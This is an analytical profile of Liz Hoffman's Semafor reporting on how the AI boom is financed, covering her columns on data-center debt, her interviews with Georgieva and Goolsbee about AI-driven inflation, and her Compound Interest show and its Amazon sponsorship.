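Hoffman's signed work on AI financing resumes in September 2025. By then Microsoft, one of the companies involved, had sponsored Signals, a Semafor news feed that launched in February 2024. The feed launched a year after the scoop, but the sponsorship is relevant to anything Semafor has published about Microsoft since.

*The AI spending boom doesn’t (entirely) deserve comparisons to past frenzies* (Hoffman, 2025) appeared just after Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. People were comparing the AI boom with railroads and fiber-optic cable, which proved useful but ruined many investors. Analysts expected the big technology companies to spend about $300 billion on AI that year, slightly more than telecom companies had spent laying cable in 2000, but Hoffman argued that the source of the money mattered more than the amount.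 Railroad and telecom builders had borrowed, so when they failed, their lenders failed too. Hoffman wrote that the AI boom was "being funded, not financed," because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were mostly spending their own profits.

When a company wastes money, its shareholders lose, and if the money was borrowed, its lenders also lose and may have to sell other assets to cover the loss. Hoffman recognised that a crash in technology stocks could force similar sales, because investors who had borrowed against those stocks would have to raise cash quickly, perhaps by selling Treasury bonds, as they had in March 2020.

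Hoffman took her counterargument from Morgan Stanley, whose analysts had found that capital spending at companies like Google and Oracle was already higher, relative to sales, than at the fracking companies of the 2010s. The figures also excluded data-center leases, a serious problem for her argument because a company that signs a long lease owes money for years, much as a borrower does. OpenAI didn't fit the argument either, since it had no profits to spend and paid for its growth by raising money.

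Evidence against Hoffman's argument soon appeared. The day after she published, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, and in October Meta sold $30 billion. Late in 2025, in a Semafor column headed "Liz's view", Hoffman wrote that the AI bubble was "starting to leak". Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, had together lost about 40 percent of their market value, or $400 billion, since mid-October.

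Hoffman blamed the $400 billion loss on both real doubts about the pace of spending and the industry's executives. Altman had bristled when a friendly investor asked how OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of commitments. His finance chief, Sarah Friar, then suggested that the government should "backstop" AI investments, which Altman had to retract. CoreWeave's chief executive twice misstated the extent of its data-center delays. These mistakes were embarrassing, but there is no way to tell how much of the loss they caused. Investors would have had good reason to worry even if Altman had answered politely, because OpenAI's commitments were many times its revenue.

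According to *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, a Fortune article (Ma, 2026), investors ordered five times as many bonds as the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) were selling in February 2026, but less than twice as many by July. The companies could still sell all their bonds, but they had less power to dictate the interest rate.

In *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (September 24, 2026), Hoffman described the patchwork behind individual data centers, made up of loans, insurance policies and payments that fall due when a project reaches a milestone. If one piece fails, the backers and insurers of the others can lose money. A typical developer borrows to build and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. If the building has no electricity, the tenant may refuse to pay, but the loan keeps accumulating interest.

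An example appeared the next day. Local officials had delayed permits that an Oracle data center needed for its power, and Oracle had declared force majeure, a legal claim that events beyond its control excuse it from a contract. Rao (2026) reported in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* that Oracle might seek to delay its lease payments. The data center's lenders could then be paid late even if customers badly wanted the chips inside.

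Two weeks later Hoffman reported in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing* (2026) that people in finance were circulating a memo from the law firm that set out worst-case scenarios for data-center debt. The firm had written the memo in March, so it had been available for about seven months when it was circulating in October. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Quinn Emanuel, which specialises in lawsuits, would profit from the disputes it was warning about.

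In *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (October 13, 2026), Ellen DiMauro and Hoffman reported on debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. They took its high interest rate and a provision tied to credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous. Such provisions usually protect lenders if a rating falls. The article is closer to Hoffman's old work than her columns are. The borrower was offering the debt to investors that week, so the terms were written down and many people had seen them. The terms are also better evidence than what lenders say about their mood, because a lender who demands a higher rate risks losing the business. Still, this was one deal, and the Norwegian project may have had problems of its own.

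Two days later, Hoffman made her broadest claim in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026). She wrote that fear and exasperation among the lenders who pay for the boom were "sharpening noticeably". Lenders are well placed to know whether money is getting scarce, but they also benefit when borrowers believe it is, because borrowers who expect to be turned down will accept worse terms. The bond figures from July are consistent with her reporting and do not depend on what lenders told her.

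On November 2, Ma (2026) also asked, in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, whether enough capital existed for everyone's plans. According to *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, Anthropic raised $100 billion when it listed its shares that autumn, while OpenAI postponed a listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and was struggling to raise $20 billion privately at $1.25 trillion. Investors therefore still had money for at least one AI company whose price they accepted.

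Blakeley also puts the hyperscalers' bond sales in 2026 at more than $350 billion. That is more than the $300 billion analysts had expected big technology companies to spend on AI in 2025, the year Hoffman wrote that the big players were not betting money they didn't have.

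## Interviews and analysis on the AI economy

Hoffman has interviewed Austan Goolsbee, the Chicago Fed president, at least three times for Semafor, and the subjects reflect how her coverage changed. In October 2024, *Goolsbee on inflation and Lina Khan’s popularity* covered prices and Khan, a prominent antitrust official. In November 2025, in *Government shutdown shifts risks to inflation, not jobs, where Fed is half-blind*, he told her that a lack of recent inflation data had left the Fed with "one eye covered". In October 2026 he told her and Rohan Goswami that AI was driving up prices. Hoffman first covered AI through a deal, in the Microsoft scoop, and in 2026 it also featured in her coverage of interest rates, oil, taxis and shopping.

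### The IMF chief on oil and AI

Hoffman's article of September 28, 2026, is about a warning from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund. The conflict in the Middle East is a supply shock that slows global growth, while the AI investment boom is a demand shock that speeds it up. Hoffman asks what happens "when one side gives".

A supply shock makes goods scarcer or more expensive to produce. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, did this to oil and gas, and almost every business uses energy. A demand shock is a sudden change in how much people and companies want to buy. When technology companies order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and buildings, their suppliers hire and expand.

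Expensive oil and AI spending push output in opposite directions, but both raise prices. If oil takes half a point off growth and AI spending adds half a point, growth looks the same as before but can be more fragile, because it now depends on companies continuing to build data centers. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the IMF's July forecast was for global growth of 3 percent in 2026, largely unchanged from its previous one.

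Georgieva had already made the argument in public, so Hoffman's article was more an explanation than a scoop. On August 25 Georgieva told reporters that the two shocks were in a "tug of war", according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). She said the oil shock had hurt less than the IMF had feared, partly because countries drew on their reserves, producers outside the Gulf supplied more, and customers used less oil.

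However, reserves run out, and in Outlook Business' *Global economy in tug of war between oil shock and AI boom*, Georgieva noted that they were shrinking as the northern winter approached. She argued that if oil prices rose again, inflation could rise too, and central banks would have to keep interest rates high. Borrowers would then pay more on their debts, and the economy would slow.

High rates would also hurt the AI boom because, as Hoffman had been reporting, its builders increasingly rely on borrowed money. A worse oil shock could therefore weaken the AI spending that had been hiding its effects. A fall in AI spending alone would be easier for central banks to handle because it would reduce both growth and inflation, so they could cut rates.

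The global average also hides large differences between countries. Georgieva said the effect on each country depends on its exposure to energy disruptions, its economic weaknesses and its place in the AI supply chain. A country that makes chips or servers may gain more from AI than it loses on fuel. One that imports oil and sells no AI hardware pays more for fuel and gains little from the AI boom to offset it.

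Georgieva repeated the argument in Singapore on October 7, in a speech covered in IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026). She added that AI investment, as a share of the world economy, would probably match or exceed what earlier generations spent on railways, electricity grids or telecom networks. Hoffman had made a similar comparison a year earlier when asking who would lose money if the boom failed, while Georgieva used it to describe the boom's size.

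### Goolsbee on AI and inflation

Georgieva described the AI boom mainly as a support for growth. Goolsbee described it as a source of inflation in the exclusive that Hoffman and Goswami published on October 13. He warned that price increases that began with data centers were reaching unrelated parts of the economy, which he called "spillover".

Goolsbee had been making this argument since May, when he challenged the idea that AI would lower inflation. When workers produce more per hour, goods cost less to make and a central bank can lower interest rates, but people may start spending the gains before they arrive. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) gives the example of an investor who buys a boat because Nvidia's shares have gone up. The purchase adds to demand for boats before AI has made them any easier to build.

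Later that month, Reuters reported that Goolsbee thought higher expectations for AI might require higher interest rates, and that a supply shock, such as expensive oil, "makes the problem worse". This is consistent with Georgieva's argument, because oil and AI can offset each other's effects on growth but not on prices.

Spillover happens when projects compete for the same workers and materials. If a company building a data center offers electricians more money, a hospital adding a wing must match the offer, wait, or give up the project. If the hospital pays more, it may charge patients more. Goolsbee told Yahoo Finance that business owners in his district were competing for "the same electricians, the same components, the same land" (Almazora, 2026, *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*).

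Goolsbee told Semafor that it was "starting to feel like aggregate overheating", which happens when total spending exceeds what the economy can produce. He said prices were rising even outside the industries closely tied to data centers. Higher pay for electricians alone is not necessarily a problem for a central bank, because if customers who pay more for construction spend less on other things, other prices may fall and overall inflation may hardly change.

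This distinction matters because supply shocks usually fade by themselves. Almazora also quotes Goolsbee as saying that overheated demand takes a long time to build up and is then "hard to get rid of". If he is right, waiting would be a mistake.

The inflation figures only partly support Goolsbee's warning. Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September, but core prices, which leave out food and energy, rose 2.6 percent. Food and energy therefore explain much of the increase, and the oil shock is a more obvious cause of their rise than data centers are. Core inflation was slightly above the 2.5 percent economists had forecast, which fits his warning but is weak evidence for it.

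Goldman Sachs economists gave a milder estimate, also reported by Almazora. They thought AI was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core inflation, on a different price index, but that only about half was a real increase in prices and the rest came from measurement problems. They expected the effect to peak at 0.5 points by the end of 2026 and shrink to 0.1 by the end of 2027, as prices for memory chips and computers rose more slowly. But Goolsbee worried about prices less directly tied to data centers. If those keep rising, Goldman's forecast will be too low even if memory chips get cheaper.

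The Fed raises interest rates to counter overheating, and in September it raised its main rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. Economists expected small businesses and households that depend on credit to bear much of the cost, because the biggest AI companies had been spending with little regard for borrowing costs. Hoffman's reporting on nervous lenders complicates this expectation, because developers who need a new loan for each data center have much more reason to care about rates than a company spending its own profits.

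Goolsbee did not have a vote on interest rates in 2026, but the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, was moving toward a similar view and called AI investment a "shock" that central bankers had to recognize. Officials also have a reason to give interviews like this one, because companies that expect the Fed to fight inflation may be slower to raise their prices. A public warning can therefore have some of the effect of a rate increase.

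Unlike with an anonymous tip, readers of an on-the-record interview know who is making a claim and can compare it with what he says elsewhere. Goolsbee repeated his inflation warning on November 19, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and added a second route to inflation. "If you hand people a trillion dollars of wealth, they're going to spend it," he said, as Schneider reported in *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge* (2026). The Semafor article gives Hoffman's opinion in a separate section headed "Liz's view", so Goolsbee's warning shouldn't be mistaken for hers.

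### Compound Interest

On March 3, 2026, Semafor launched Compound Interest, a weekly audio and video show that Hoffman hosts, usually with Goswami. *Semafor launches Compound Interest, a new video & audio show* (Keidan, 2026) announced a first season of twenty episodes with executives from industries such as hotels, healthcare and credit cards. No guest on the fifteen interview episodes through June 9 ran a company that develops large AI models. Most run or invest in businesses that AI may change, and they have shareholders or customers to reassure.

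The first guest was Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive. He expects self-driving taxis to replace much of the driving that people now do for the company. The cars will still need charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance and someone to decide where they wait. Khosrowshahi wants Uber to organize this work for fleets that large financial firms would own, and he called robotaxis "another trillion dollar plus opportunity", according to Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026). He did not say in that answer whether he meant sales, profit or market value, or when Uber might reach the figure.

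Uber has about 9.5 million drivers and couriers, and Hoffman asked Khosrowshahi what it was like to run a company knowing that "eventually most of those humans are going to go away". He said the change would take a long time and compared the future to a chip factory, where people oversee the machines that do the manufacturing. This is a poor comparison for reassuring drivers, since a modern factory needs few people relative to its output. Hoffman then asked about Uber's new robotaxi business, so he didn't have to estimate how many of the 9.5 million would find jobs overseeing machines.

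She was more persistent about money, asking Khosrowshahi who would get the savings from replacing drivers. He replied, "Honestly, it remains to be seen." He said Uber handles more than $200 billion of bookings a year and keeps about 20 percent, which leaves roughly $160 billion for drivers, couriers, restaurants and others. He expected most of the money to keep going to this group, but with robotaxis it would also include the owners of the cars and the companies that make the software.

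Semafor's summary of the interview is more optimistic than Khosrowshahi's answer. Semafor predicts that the savings "can probably be shared generously enough to keep partners happy", a judgment placed under "The News", where readers of the Semaform would expect facts. In the same section, Semafor also reports evidence against his case. Waymo, Google's sister company, had worked with Uber in Atlanta and Austin but launched without it in Dallas and Orlando, and Uber's shares had fallen 25 percent since October.

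Hoffman also asked about an Uber program that pays drivers to label data for AI companies while they wait for rides. She called it "a little grim", though she said she understood why it made sense for Uber and perhaps for the drivers. Khosrowshahi called the program great and talked about flexible work. When she asked again how big the business was, he said it would reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and could grow to a billion. That estimate is useful to Uber's shareholders, but the exchange did not cover what drivers earn from the work.

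In June the show turned to AI shopping agents, programs that find and buy things on a customer's behalf. Klarna, a payments company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, needs them to choose it over a credit card or a rival. An agent might make that choice for them, and advertising or a pleasant checkout page would not influence it. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, argued that agents would not destroy brand loyalty and that people who prefer Klarna will still want it, however the checkout changes.

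As evidence, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna wins "on preference" when it appears beside other companies that offer instalments. But that describes people choosing for themselves. A shopper who tells an agent to buy running shoes as cheaply as possible may never mention how to pay, and the company that built the agent could set the default payment method. His claim may therefore hold only for loyal customers.

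Hoffman's questions about credit drew on her years of covering banks. She asked how a two-year Klarna loan differs from a credit card if the borrower can't afford either. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's loans have fixed terms and that its average balance is about $100, compared with $5,000 or $6,000 on a card, but he conceded that some customers would borrow too much. When he described a future in which investors fund such loans, she brought up mortgage bonds, whose buyers had wrongly assumed that people would pay the mortgage before anything else. She asked why people would feel more bound to repay an instalment loan.

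On the show, Hoffman gives her opinions in passing, without the label they carry in her columns on the AI bubble and its debts. When she questioned Khosrowshahi, she took for granted that most driving jobs would disappear. In the same episode she said that Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars on "a rolling two-year clock" and had not delivered. Before the Klarna interview, she called the company's decision to stop using Salesforce's business software "kind of the first shot fired" in the trouble now facing software companies. These remarks are too brief to include the evidence and counterarguments found in her columns.

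The subject closest to AI safety in the episode notes for Semafor's *Compound Interest* (2026) through mid-June is military technology. The March 17 notes describe an interview with David Ulevitch, an investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who didn't want the "moral liability" of deciding how the Pentagon uses weapons built by Silicon Valley. His position is about who is responsible for a weapon, not whether people can control an AI system.

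### Amazon's sponsorship

Amazon Business, which sells supplies to companies, sponsors the season. Its parent, Amazon, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and is one of the biggest builders of data centers. Amazon also owns Zoox, a robotaxi developer, so it had a commercial interest in the subject of the first episode.

Semafor names Amazon Business as the sponsor in each episode's notes, but the notes through mid-June do not mention Amazon's AI investments or Zoox. A listener would have to know about them already to see why the sponsorship might matter to an interview about AI.

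The arrangement goes further than ordinary advertising. Instead of standard ad breaks, Keidan announced conversations with an Amazon executive on topics that included "AI-driven solutions". Rachel Oppenheim, who runs Semafor's commercial side, was to conduct them. On June 16 she also interviewed the head of Amazon Business for a full episode in the same feed as Hoffman's interviews. A note at the end of the episode's description identifies it as "commercial content" that Semafor's studio produced with the sponsor.

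Hoffman therefore did not have to interview the sponsor herself, which gave her some separation from it. Semafor did not say in the launch announcement or the episode notes whether Amazon had any say over her guests or questions, and there is no evidence that it influenced either.
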